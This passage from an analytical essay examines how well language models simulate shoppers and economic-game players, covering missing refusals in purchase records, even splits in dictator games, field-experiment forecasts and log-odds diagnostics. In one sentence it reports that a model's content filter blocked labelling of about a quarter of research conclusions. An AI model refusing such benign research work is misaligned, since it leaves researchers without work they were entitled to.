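Amazon's records come closer to the full choice set because they include the page that the shopper saw. But Lu and colleagues left scrolling out of the actions they modelled, so the model's input doesn't show whether the shopper reached the products at the bottom of the page. The model also received no product pictures. A shopper may therefore have considered far fewer products than the page listed, or more if another shop's website was open.

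Non-purchases are often missing from the records. H&M's data omit days without sales, and supermarket receipts omit people who looked round and left. The London survey has a similar gap, since someone who stayed at home because the train was too expensive made no trip to report.

Stock-outs create another problem, because sales then understate demand. In the coffee example, 40 of 100 shoppers would buy the plain pack at $6 and 31 at $7. If the shop has only 30 packs each day, it sells 30 at either price. A model that correctly predicted demand would seem to be 10 packs too high at $6, and a researcher who trusted the sales figures would conclude that price has no effect. The same problem arises with clothes when a product is in stock but not in the customer's size.

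Prices also respond to demand. A shop marks down trousers that aren't selling and keeps popular ones at full price. Suppose 10 of 100 shoppers buy a pair for $20 in September. By January the style is less popular and only 5 would pay $20, so the shop cuts the price to $15 and sells 8. The discount raised January sales from 5 to 8, but the shop's records show 10 sales at $20 and 8 at $15.

A language model could match these records for the wrong reason. Gui and Toubia's distinction between prices shoppers happen to find and prices an experimenter sets applies here too. A model that treats a low price as a sign of an unpopular product would predict purchases well in the January sales but badly in an experiment. Fitting a and b to such records could even worsen a good forecast by shrinking a correct price response.

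To measure properly how customers respond to price, economists look for price changes that have nothing to do with what customers want, such as those caused by a rise in the cost of coffee beans, or persuade a shop to set prices at random. Huang and Wang's simulator learned from prices that H&M had chosen itself, which may have depended on what customers wanted.

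## Economic games and field experiments

The rules of an economic game list everything a player can do, so a researcher can put every option into the prompt, as with the gambles. Sales records, by contrast, rarely show what shoppers turned down. The model's predictions about the players still come from its training, which includes many published accounts of how people play. In field experiments, researchers change something in people's ordinary lives and measure how those people respond, without controlling all their options.

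### How people divide £10

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing in the dictator game and accept any offer above zero in the ultimatum game.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students in London, to play several social-preference games. The researchers then picked one game at random and paid each player their earnings from it.

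| Amount offered out of £10 | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 3% |
| Half | 25% | 37% |
| Any other amount | 38% | 60% |

People gave more when the other player could punish them for a low offer. In the ultimatum game, 14% of responders rejected the offer they received, and about as many rejected a fixed offer of £5, which was an even split. No single amount accounted for more than 37% of the offers in either game, so a good forecast has to reproduce the spread as well as the average.

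### Models that split evenly every time

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated games that Mei and colleagues (2024) had played with ChatGPT, and compared four newer models with the human data from the 2024 study. Each model made every decision 100 times. In the dictator game, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Qwen model gave away more than people did on average. GPT-4o always gave $50 out of $100. As the responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 in all 100 runs, while people demanded more.

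Assumed rationality would explain why GPT-4o accepted $1, but not why it gave money away as dictator, since a player who cared only about money would have kept the whole $100. Training a model to be agreeable could produce both the generosity and the acceptance of a low offer. A company that used such a model to simulate customers' reactions to an unfair price rise might wrongly conclude that hardly anyone would stop buying in protest.

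The absence of real money may also help explain GPT-4o's constant even split. *Imagine being a nice guy* compared people who played dictator games for money with people who only imagined the money. Even small payments made equal splits less common and both spiteful and generous choices more common. GPT-4o's behavior resembles an exaggerated version of how people play when no money is at stake. Wang and colleagues asked the models to play the games themselves, so the results don't show what the models would have predicted about human players.

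Wang and colleagues also measured how much each model's answers varied. They divided the standard deviation of the answers by the range of possible answers and averaged the result over five decisions. Three were the decisions made in the three roles of the dictator and ultimatum games, and the other two were how much to pay into a shared fund and how many boxes to open when one of them hid a bomb.

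| Player | Average spread of answers |
|---|---|
| People | 0.231 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.110 |
| GPT-4o | 0.054 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.030 |

Despite this narrow spread, GPT-4o passed what Wang and colleagues call a Turing test in every game. The test draws one answer from the model and one from the human data, then checks which is more common among people. This favours a model that always gives the most popular answer. In Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's ultimatum game, a model that offered half every time would never lose the comparison, because no other offer was as common, but it would mispredict the offers of 63% of the people. Llama's answers varied almost as much as people's, but Llama failed the test in two games.

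The way a prompt presents the options can also affect the model's answers, even when the prompt contains every option. When Wang and colleagues replaced an open question with a list of 21 amounts, the average answer changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision.

These models are no longer the newest, but Huang and colleagues found the same lack of variety in the general-purpose models they tested in 2026, partly on economic games.

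### The right profit from the wrong decisions

A model can match people on the result of a game while playing it quite differently. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had three models play the seller in an auction. In each of 60 rounds, the seller set a reserve price (the lowest price at which the item could be sold) and then learned the profit from the sale. Each model simulated 40 sellers, each with the age, gender and field of study of a real person.

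| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

The profits were almost the same because competition between bidders usually pushes the final price above the reserve price. A researcher who compared only profits would have approved all three models. But a company testing new auction rules would need to know how sellers set reserve prices, and the simulated sellers were much more cautious and more alike than real ones.

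Feng and colleagues then showed the models part of a real person's record and asked them to continue it in the same way. The gap narrowed, but the models' decisions still varied less than people's.

### Building a population from three kinds of player

If one model can't represent a varied population, a researcher can try combining several personas. Horton and colleagues did this with dictator games in which the player picks one of two allocations. In one game, the player can keep 600 points and give the other person 400, or keep 300 and give 700. The second allocation gives the player 300 fewer points without increasing the total.

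Horton and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 in the 2023 first draft of their paper, and now call those models "woefully out-of-date". For the 2026 version they tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model on games from a 2002 experiment. Without a persona, none of the models chose as people had. Llama tended to make selfish choices, while the other three tended to choose the largest total payoff. The 2002 paper was almost certainly in their training data, so a model can be trained on an experiment's results and still not choose as its participants did.

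Horton and colleagues then gave the models three personas. One cared only about fairness, another only about the total payoff, and another only about its own payoff. The models followed these instructions almost perfectly. The researchers next looked for the mixture of personas that best matched the human choices in six games:

predicted share = w₁ × (share of efficient players) + w₂ × (share of fair players) + w₃ × (share of selfish players)

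Each share is the proportion of players of that kind who choose the first allocation. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 37% efficient, 10% fair and 53% selfish.

Horton and colleagues tested the mixtures on two-stage games, in which one player either accepts a fixed allocation or lets the other player choose between two others. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with the mixtures. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 43 and 31 percentage points, so the improvement is large but the forecasts are still poor. Guessing 50% every time in the original six games would give a mean squared error of 0.074. The two-stage games might be harder, but Horton and colleagues don't report the error from guessing 50% on them.

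The experiment also does not show how much the language model contributed. In the six simple games, the payoffs determine which allocation is selfish, fair or efficient, so a spreadsheet formula could have made the three personas' choices. The weights came from human data. The method should be more useful when the options are described in words, as products usually are, and the model has to work out which one a thrifty or generous person would prefer.

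### From the laboratory to the street

Even a perfect forecast of a dictator game would be of limited use if people behave differently outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether they do by observing the same participants in both settings. Participants played the games, and later that week each left the laboratory with £30 in notes and coins and met a research assistant. Depending on the day, the assistant asked for help with two boxes, a phone to make a call, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

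Most people helped with the boxes (88%) and lent their phone (70%), while between 33% and 58% gave money. Their decisions in the games hardly predicted who would help. Only one of the 48 correlations between games and field behaviour was statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. Most of the correlations between one game and another were significant, so people evidently play such games in a consistent way.

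The experiment had an average of about 55 people in each situation, so it could easily have missed a weak link. The published version of the study, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), adds a meta-analysis of earlier research. Across those studies, about 40% of the correlations between laboratory and field were significant, and the average correlation was 0.14. With 55 people, an experiment would detect a true correlation of that size less than one time in five. A correlation of 0.14 is weak, because it means that play in the laboratory accounts for only about 2% of the variation in field behaviour. Kutzner and colleagues nevertheless describe the relationship between laboratory games and field behaviour as moderate.

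These correlations concern which people give more than others. The average amount given can also change when people don't know they are being studied. In *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving*, Winking and Mizer (2013) gave money to strangers in public under a believable pretext, with a chance to share it with another stranger nearby. Almost none shared it. Many more people did when the researchers told them beforehand that they were in an experiment.

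In *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban concluded that, to the extent that the method works, all of the giving in dictator games comes from people knowing they are in an experiment. He added that it would be hasty to make too much of one study of one population.

By contrast, another hidden experiment found a large degree of generous behaviour. In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop (2012) sent people in a Dutch city transparent envelopes of cash that appeared to have reached the wrong address. The cash visibly belonged to someone else, so returning it was a matter of honesty as well as generosity, whereas Winking and Mizer's participants believed that the money was theirs.

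In a comment on Decision Science News, Guido Biele objected that a laboratory game explicitly introduces the other player, which makes it much more obvious that people could share the money. On the street, people may never have thought of giving half of it to a stranger. In consumer research terms, sharing was in their choice set but perhaps not in their consideration set.

If Biele is right, economic games are unlike ordinary life because they give people a complete list of options, which is also what makes them a clean test. The coffee survey had the same problem. Listing every option in a prompt may improve a model's predictions of choices in a laboratory game but worsen its predictions of choices in a shop.

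### What 78% accuracy means for 276 field experiments

Horton and colleagues also simulated a field experiment in which Horton had found that employers facing a minimum wage hire workers who would have earned more anyway. They asked models to hire a dishwasher from applicants with different experience and wage demands, then raised the lowest wage. On average across the models, the choices shifted towards more experienced applicants with higher wages, as in the real experiment. The researchers compared only the direction of the shift, and they had chosen which experiment to simulate.

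Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested predictions of direction on a much larger scale. They collected 276 field-experiment papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024, on topics such as hiring discrimination, school incentives and household finance. Claude 3 Opus extracted a description of each experiment and a list of its conclusions. Manual checks removed 377 conclusions that were incomprehensible or didn't appear in the papers, leaving 1,261.

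For each conclusion, Claude wrote two false alternatives. If the true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment, one alternative was that they increase it and the other was that the two are unrelated. A GPT model then read the description of the experiment and chose one of the three statements. The model was therefore forecasting the result, not simulating the participants. Chen and colleagues asked each question 20 times.

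| Model | Correct when answering at once | Correct when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but a forecaster can do better with very little knowledge. Journals prefer experiments that find an effect, and researchers usually test treatments they expect to work. Suppose 90% of the true conclusions report an effect, and 70% of those effects go in the direction the researchers hoped for. A forecaster who always predicted an effect in that direction would be right 63% of the time.

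GPT-4o's score on Liang's completeness measure depends heavily on the baseline. If every conclusion were predictable in principle, GPT-4o would remove 67% of the errors made by a random guesser, but only 41% of those made by someone who always picks the hoped-for effect. Chen and colleagues don't report a simple baseline like the second one, so their 78% figure is hard to interpret.

The descriptions could also have hinted at the results. Chen and colleagues checked that none of them contained the conclusions, but each one stated the experiment's goal and the outcomes it measured, and the papers' authors wrote those statements after seeing the results. For example, an author who found that reminders increased savings may describe the goal as testing whether reminders help people save.

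The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how well a model predicts the size of effects. Chen and colleagues removed exact numbers from 86 of the conclusions, so that "increases income by 30%" became "increases income". A shop owner deciding whether to offer a discount needs to know if sales will rise by 2% or 30%, and a model could score 100% on this test without being able to predict which.

### Consistent errors, topics and recall

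GPT-4o was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%, so its average accuracy of 78% isn't the chance that any particular prediction is right. The model usually gives the same answer on every run, so a researcher can't detect a bad prediction by repeating the question.

Chen and colleagues wanted to know which conclusions the models got wrong. They had Claude label each one by topic, such as gender, ethnicity or ethical dilemmas, and by whether its content was positive or negative. Their regressions only weakly support their claim that complex social issues are a particular challenge for the models, because no topic had a significant effect by itself. Some combinations of labels did, and the models tended to do better on conclusions about ethnicity when the content was positive. But for GPT-4o with reasoning, the most accurate setup, the labels together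 explained 1.7% of the variation in accuracy, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.319). Claude's content filter also prevented it from labelling about a quarter of the conclusions, which may include some of the most sensitive ones.

The correct answers could also come from recall, since most of these papers were public long before the models' training ended. Chen and colleagues compared accuracy by year of publication and found that GPT-4o was most accurate on papers from 2024, even though its training data stopped in October 2023.

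Journal publication after the model's training cutoff does not rule out recall, because economists usually circulate drafts for years before a journal publishes them. The paper by Horton and colleagues, for example, was public in January 2023 and had a new version in February 2026. A better check would use the date of the first public draft. If accuracy stayed at 78% for experiments whose results nobody had posted before the cutoff, recall could not explain it.

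Horton and colleagues ran a different check, using a well-known survey question about fairness. In the original survey, 82% of people said it was unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. They gave GPT-4 political personas, translated the question into ten languages and replaced the shovels with other goods, such as bread before a holiday. GPT-4 still generally rated the price rises as fairer with right-leaning personas than with left-leaning ones, so it was not just repeating an answer about shovels, although it may have been repeating common generalisations about political groups. In the original version of the question, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times for about half of the combinations of persona and price.

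### Survey experiments with known effect sizes

Predicting the size of an effect is a harder test. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. In each, randomly assigned groups read different messages or questions, and the researchers compared their answers.

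Hewitt and colleagues described participants with various demographic profiles to GPT-4, showed it what each group had read, and asked how each participant would answer. They used the difference between two groups' simulated answers as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. Recall of published results is unlikely to explain this accuracy, because the correlation was similarly high for experiments that hadn't been published when the model's training ended.

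A later version, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, appeared in *Nature* with a slightly revised archive of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The economist Steve Bickley commented that models such as GPT-4 could predict the outcomes of many experiments surprisingly well. But the predictions were systematically too large, which doesn't lower a correlation. Suppose three posters would raise coffee sales by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12. The correlation is 1 and the shop would pick the right poster, but it would expect three times the actual benefit and might pay too much for the printing.

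Results from other collections of experiments are less favourable. Feng and colleagues cite a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects. Toubia and colleagues, whose panel supplied the personality scores for the grocery experiment, repeated behavioural experiments on simulated versions of their participants, and about half of 11 aggregate effects replicated. These percentages are not comparable with a correlation of 0.85, or with each other, because the studies used different experiments and different standards for success.

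### Why predictions are worse in the field

The survey experiments measured what people said. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues found low correlations in field experiments and when predicting how effects differ by gender or ethnicity. The field experiment result is what one would expect if language models had learned more about what people say than about what they do.

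However, field experiments are harder to predict for other reasons too. Their effects are often small, so random error makes up more of the differences between them. The highest correlation that any forecaster can reach is

highest correlation = √[variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of sampling error)]

Suppose sampling error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, a forecaster who knew every true effect would reach a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects. If the true effects have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same forecaster would reach 0.71. A low correlation in field experiments could therefore come partly from noise in the human data.

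The *Nature* version also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in all. The correlations were lower than for the survey experiments but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. The experts presumably considered real behaviour as well as survey answers, so their difficulty suggests these effects are hard for anyone to predict.

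The low field correlations are consistent with Chen and colleagues' 78%. If ten reminders to save money all raise savings a little, it is easy to predict the direction of each effect but may be almost impossible to predict which reminder works best. A company that already plans to send a reminder needs the second prediction.

Survey experiments and field experiments differ in their treatments, participants and effect sizes, so comparing them can't show whether models predict what people say better than what they do. A comparison of paying and non-paying groups, which SimBench lacked, would help here too. Researchers could test a treatment such as a coffee discount in both groups, then check whether the model predicted its effect on the non-paying group's answers better than its effect on the paying group's purchases, after allowing for sampling error.

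### Training on experiments and correcting with people

To improve predictions, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 past experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). On studies not in the training data, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. This supports training on individual answers instead of published conclusions, since a conclusion usually omits how many people did something else. But as with Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, the gain may not carry over to a different task such as forecasting sales.

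Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as a Source of Human Behavioral Data*, consider simulated participants too unreliable to replace people. They propose combining a model's predictions with a smaller human experiment. In its simplest form, the calculation is

estimated effect = predicted effect in a large sample + (real effect − predicted effect) in the human sample

Suppose a model predicts that free delivery would raise purchases by 9 percentage points among a shop's 10,000 customers. The shop then tries it on 400 of them and finds a rise of 4 points, where the model had predicted 10. The model overestimated the effect by 6 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 customers is 9 − 6 = 3 points. This correction works whatever caused the overestimate.

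GPT-4o's predictions make the estimate more precise only if they help explain how individual customers differ. If it predicted the same behaviour for everyone, as it did in the dictator game, the large simulated sample would not improve on the estimate from the 400 real customers alone.

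## Telling missing alternatives apart from other causes

A small human sample can correct a forecast without showing why it was wrong. The cause may be text that leaves out the options people turned down. To find out, a researcher has to work out what errors each possible cause would produce, then look for results that a given cause can't explain.

| Possible cause | Error it predicts | Result that would count against it |
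|---|---|---|
| Missing non-purchases | Too many purchases at every price, by a constant amount in log-odds unless price affects who writes | Restoring the refusals to the training data leaves the error unchanged |
| Selectively missing rivals | Wrong trade-offs between products, sometimes with shoppers preferring to pay more | Naming every rival in the training data leaves the error unchanged |
| Price read as a clue | Demand that falls too slowly as price rises, or even increases | Telling the model that the price was random changes nothing |
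| Undue weight on whatever the prompt mentions | Values that change with the length or wording of a description | Adding irrelevant details changes nothing |
| Stated-preference talk | Forecasts that match unpaid answers but exceed paid purchases | Forecasts miss unpaid answers by as much as paid ones |
| Training that rewards agreement | Too many yeses, whatever the product | The model makes the same error before post-training |
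| Assumed rationality | Too strong a response to price or expected value, and too few human biases | Forecasts for fully described gambles follow people's choices more closely than expected value |
| Compressed variety | Too little disagreement within groups, often with too much between them | Simulated answers vary as much as people's within each group |
| Recall | Good forecasts of published results and worse ones of new results | Forecasts are as good for results that nobody had published when training ended |
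| Faulty benchmark | An error that depends on how researchers collected the human data | The error is the same against a second benchmark that records every option |

Several causes can affect the same forecast and partly cancel out. A result in the last column is therefore evidence that a cause doesn't explain one particular error, but that cause may still matter for other products or models.

### The log-odds test

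The cheapest test needs only the shares of people and simulated consumers who buy at several prices. The researcher converts both into log-odds and fits a straight line:

human log-odds = α + β × model's log-odds

For a perfect forecast, α is 0 and β is 1. The table applies the test to the coffee example, with three models that make different errors.

| | $4 | $6 | $8 | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
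| People who buy | 60% | 40% | 23% | | |
| Model that says yes too often | 73% | 55% | 35% | −0.6 | 1 |
| Model that responds four times too strongly to price | 83% | 17% | 1% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model that reads price as a clue | 29% | 40% | 29% | −0.4 | 0 |

The model that predicts too many purchases has a pure level error. Its log-odds are 0.6 too high at every price but change with price exactly as people's do. Missing non-purchases would produce this pattern as long as price doesn't affect who writes. A β far from 1 needs at least one other cause, such as buyers posting more often when they find a bargain.

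However, a pure level error doesn't prove that non-purchases are missing from the text. Post-training that mildly favours agreement can produce the same shift of 0.6, and so can hypothetical bias. If everyone says they would pay $1.75 more than they really would, the log-odds of a yes rise by 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7 at every price. A model that imitated those survey answers perfectly would have an α of −0.7 and a β of 1 when compared with real purchases. If each person instead overstates their true value by 35%, α is still −0.7 but β rises to 1.35. The people who value the coffee most then overstate by the most dollars, which spreads out the stated values and flattens the demand curve.

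The researcher can also fit the line separately to paid choices and to unpaid answers about the same product. If α is −0.7 for the paid choices and 0 for the unpaid answers, the model has probably learned what people say they would do. If α is well below zero for both, hypothetical bias can't be the whole explanation.

The researcher can also compare products. If missing non-purchases cause the level error, it should be larger for coffee than for laptops. A general habit of agreeing would presumably raise the log-odds of both by about the same amount.

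The fitting itself can create misleading results. If all 50 runs return yes, the estimated log-odds are infinite, so it is better to read the model's probabilities directly, as Sun and Zhang did for nappies. Random error in the model's log-odds pushes β towards zero, which could be mistaken for assumed rationality. Each product also needs its own α, because otherwise differences between products can distort the estimated effect of price.

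Finally, β must be free to take any value. The corrections a and b in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* serve the same purposes as α and β, but the method allows only positive values of b, so it cannot detect a model that responds to price in the wrong direction.

### Customers who lose interest

Sales conversations are a rare record of people who decided not to buy. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, where a language model sells to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 were followed by a verified payment. Chen gave a simulated parent the real conversation up to some point and asked for the next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

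In the main test, with 374 conversations and a Claude model as the parent, the simulated messages averaged 0.40 steps too high for customers who never paid and 0.09 steps too high for those who did.

| Messages from customers who never paid | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering a purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Deciding to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |

In one case, a real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated one asked about the price. Missing non-purchases would explain why the simulated parents showed no resistance, but would also lead to too many purchases, and the simulated parents were no more likely than the real ones to reach the point of deciding.

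Chen blames post-training, which rewards helpful and engaged conversation and contains few examples of people losing interest. In this explanation, refusals are still missing, but from post-training rather than from the web text used earlier. Chen did not test a base model, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

Chen then changed the prompt to say that the simulated parent could be uninterested or impatient. Its messages were now 0.10 steps too high for non-buyers and 0.19 steps too low for buyers. Chen concludes that the model could now simulate disinterest but not match it to the right customers, and that better prompts can't solve the problem.

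Even a perfect simulator would fail the standard that conclusion sets. Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations so far. Fifty of them now refuse and never pay, while the other 50 ask about the price and 25 of those pay. Nothing in the conversations distinguishes these customers yet, so a perfect simulator refuses half the time for all of them. It then appears to refuse too rarely for the 75 non-buyers, 67% of whom refused, and too often for the 25 buyers, none of whom did. Chen's instructed simulator shows the same pattern.

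A fairer measure is the average over all customers, with buyers and non-buyers weighted by their numbers in the full dataset. By this measure, adding the instruction to the prompt cuts the level error from about 0.31 steps to 0.02. The model could evidently write reluctant messages once the prompt allowed them, so a lack of refusals in its training text can't be the full explanation. The evidence comes from a single service and relies on a language model's scoring, although a scoring model from another developer gave similar results.

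### Training on purchases alone

Gui and Toubia came closest to testing the effect of missing non-purchases directly, in an experiment designed to find out whether unblinded prompts protect a model from irrelevant training data. They added 10,000 records from a public collection of Amazon purchase histories to their survey answers about groceries. The Amazon records don't include products that shoppers declined to buy.

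Each record became a question about an online shopper who sees a product at a certain price and decides to "purchase" or "not purchase". The collection contains only purchases, so the recorded decision was always to buy. Gui and Toubia again fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on three groups of groceries and household goods and tested it on the fourth.

| Survey prompts in training | Prompts in testing | Mean absolute error, survey only | Mean absolute error, survey and Amazon |
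|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Blinded | 0.134 | 0.233 |
| Blinded | Unblinded | 0.128 | 0.126 |
| Unblinded | Blinded | 0.130 | 0.145 |
| Unblinded | Unblinded | 0.113 | 0.120 |

With all prompts blinded, the purchase records raised the model's error by 10 percentage points. The survey questions were set in a grocery shop and the Amazon questions online, so the model could have distinguished the two sources, but the purchases still affected its grocery forecasts.

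A general shift towards yes could produce an increase of this size. Tigre and Souto (2026) report in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* that when the survey was later repeated with other participants, they said yes to 44% of the offers. If the original respondents said yes at the same rate, and if Gui and Toubia trained on all of their answers for three of the four groups (roughly 30,000), adding 10,000 purchases would have raised the share of yeses in the training data from 44% to 58%.

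Yet the same model had an error of only 0.126 when the test prompt explained that the price was random, so the purchase records had not erased what it learned from the survey. It seems to have learned two patterns, and the prompt determined which one it used. Smaller differences in the table mean little, because with about 90 human answers and 50 model answers for each product and price, sampling error alone would give a perfect model a mean absolute error of up to about 0.07.

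The experiment is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the missing refusals. The Amazon shoppers also bought other kinds of products, spent their own money and faced prices that weren't set at random. Any of these differences could have made the grocery forecasts worse. Gui and Toubia themselves attribute the damage to blinded prompts that leave the model unable to separate observational from experimental data.

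Mean absolute error also does not record whether forecasts are too high or too low. Leaving out non-purchases should make them too high, but an error of 0.233 could equally come from forecasts that are too low or from a demand curve that slopes the wrong way. Most importantly, Gui and Toubia did not train a model on the same records with the declined offers restored, so we cannot tell how much of the increase came from leaving those offers out.

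### The missing comparison

Nobody can add the refusals back to those purchase histories, because they were never recorded. Starting with complete records and deleting some of the refusals is easier. The Amazon sessions that Lu and colleagues collected could provide such records, since most ended without a purchase. Records from a shop that set its prices at random would be even better.

Suppose such a shop offers a $6 pack of coffee to 100 people and 40 buy it. The researcher fine-tunes four copies of the same model, each on the grocery survey plus one of these sets of records.

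| Records added to the survey | Purchases | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases only | 40 | 0 |
| Purchases only, with the rival coffees listed | 40 | 0 |
| Complete records | 40 | 60 |
| Random 40 of the complete records | 16 | 24 |

All four copies then forecast demand for new products at several prices, and the log-odds test measures their errors. If the missing refusals cause the error, the copy trained on purchases alone will have a strongly negative α, and the copy trained on complete records will have an α closer to zero. The copy trained on the random 40 records shows whether the improvement comes from the refusals or from having more data. The copy given the rival coffees shows how much listing them helps when refusals are still missing. If all four copies make the same error, the cause must be something they share, such as the survey or the original model.

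A more convincing version would delete different proportions of the refusals. If a model learned only from these records and reproduced them faithfully, α would be the natural logarithm of the fraction of refusals kept: −0.7 for one in two, −1.6 for one in five and −3.0 for one in 20. The survey and the model's earlier training would weaken the effect, but an error that grew steadily as more refusals were deleted would be hard to attribute to anything other than the missing refusals.

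This experiment would still concern fine-tuning, where a small set of examples at the end of training can have a large influence. A model's original training text contains many other clues about how often people buy things, including research reports. To test how omissions from that text affect a model, researchers would have to train models from scratch, probably small ones, on text with and without accounts of people declining to buy.

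### Adding options to the prompt

Researchers who can't retrain a model can add the missing options to the prompt. But models give undue weight to whatever a prompt mentions, as in the step-shaped demand curve for Coca-Cola. A forecast may therefore change because the model now accounts for the added options or merely because the prompt contains new words.

Very small changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's choices. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asked four open models to choose between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Adding five blank lines after the question lowered the probability that Gemma 4 12B would choose the cheaper flight from 91.5% to 59.3%. Mohammadi picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it isn't typical, but adding one sentence saying that the respondent was a consumer also brought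 the probability close to 50%.

Mohammadi then rewrote the flight question in 1,024 equivalent ways and added the word "only" before the lower price in each. With a model called Muse Glimmer, the added word made the cheaper flight more likely in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and made no difference in the other 248. A researcher who tried a single wording could have reported any of these results.

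A better test of added options would use three versions of the coffee question, each worded in many ways. The first mentions only the $6 pack. The second adds that the shop's own brand costs $4 and is in stock, and the third adds that the own brand costs $4 but has sold out. The second and third use almost the same words, but only the second gives the shopper another coffee to buy.

| Other coffee in the prompt | Share who buy the $6 pack | Log-odds |
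|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 0.20 |
| Own brand at $4, sold out | 45% | −0.20 |
| Own brand at $4, in stock | 38% | −0.49 |

Mentioning the cheaper coffee lowers the log-odds by 0.40, and making it available lowers them by another 0.29. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would attribute the whole 0.69 drop to the coffee being available.

People should answer the same three versions, because seeing a sold-out coffee at $4 might make $6 seem expensive to them too. If availability changes the model's answers about as much as people's, the model can use an alternative once the prompt mentions it. Its error with the original prompt would then come from not supplying the alternative itself. Training text that leaves out alternatives could cause that error, but so could a tendency to answer the question as written, so the prompt test can't replace the training experiment.

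### Causes of five reported mismatches

GPT-4o-mini's inverted-U demand curve is the clearest case. A constant shift in log-odds moves a curve up or down but can't make purchases rise with price. Selective comparisons between rivals can reverse the effect of price, but they would have to do so only at low prices, where the curve rises. The shape fits much better with the explanation that the model used price as a clue to other conditions. The model inferred past prices and expiry dates from the current price, and GPT-4o's curve sloped downwards after Kong and colleagues described the experiment in the prompt.

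GPT-3.5 Turbo valued the laptop projector at about three times the human figure. A level error can't explain this either, because it leaves the value of a feature unchanged. Enthusiastic reviewers can inflate a feature's value, but this laptop was hypothetical and had none. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured pancake-flavoured toothpaste, so it may have overweighted anything the prompt presented as new. Without extra training, GPT-4o valued the projector much as people did. This suggests a weakness of the older model, although the two models' training texts may also have differed. Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo about an equally novel but useless feature would test whether novelty explains the error.

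GPT-3.5 Turbo's value for fluoride rose from $4.42 in a repeat of the pilot to $8.20 in a later study that also varied the flavour. The model presumably had the same training text both times, so the text alone can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the model gave too much weight to the longer product descriptions.

Among simulated low-income customers, 95% refused both laptops, compared with 49% of people. Missing non-purchases would cause the opposite error, too many predicted purchases. In log-odds of buying, the forecast for this group was 3.0 too low, an error as large as the one in the online posts example but with the opposite sign. For the three richer groups, the forecasts were 0.7, 1.5 and 0.5 too high. A general omission from the text would not make the error change direction between income groups, but it would change direction if the persona had too much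 influence on the model's choices. If that is the cause, removing income from the prompt should bring the refusal rate much closer to the human one.

In the dictator game, GPT-4o always gave away half the money. The rules let it choose any amount, so missing options don't explain the result. It is also unlikely that the model was repeating published results, since those show that many people give nothing. The generosity could come from training that rewards agreeable behaviour, or from pretraining text about what people would do with imaginary money. Testing the model before post-training would help to separate these two causes. Asking it to predict what paid players do would show whether the error affects its forecasts or only its own play.

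Missing non-purchases are not the best explanation for any of the five. They better explain cases where models stay too interested or buy too often, as Chen's simulated parents and the simulated Amazon shoppers did. But in both cases, we would expect much the same error from training that rewards agreement or finishing a task.

### What human data can correct and what they can explain

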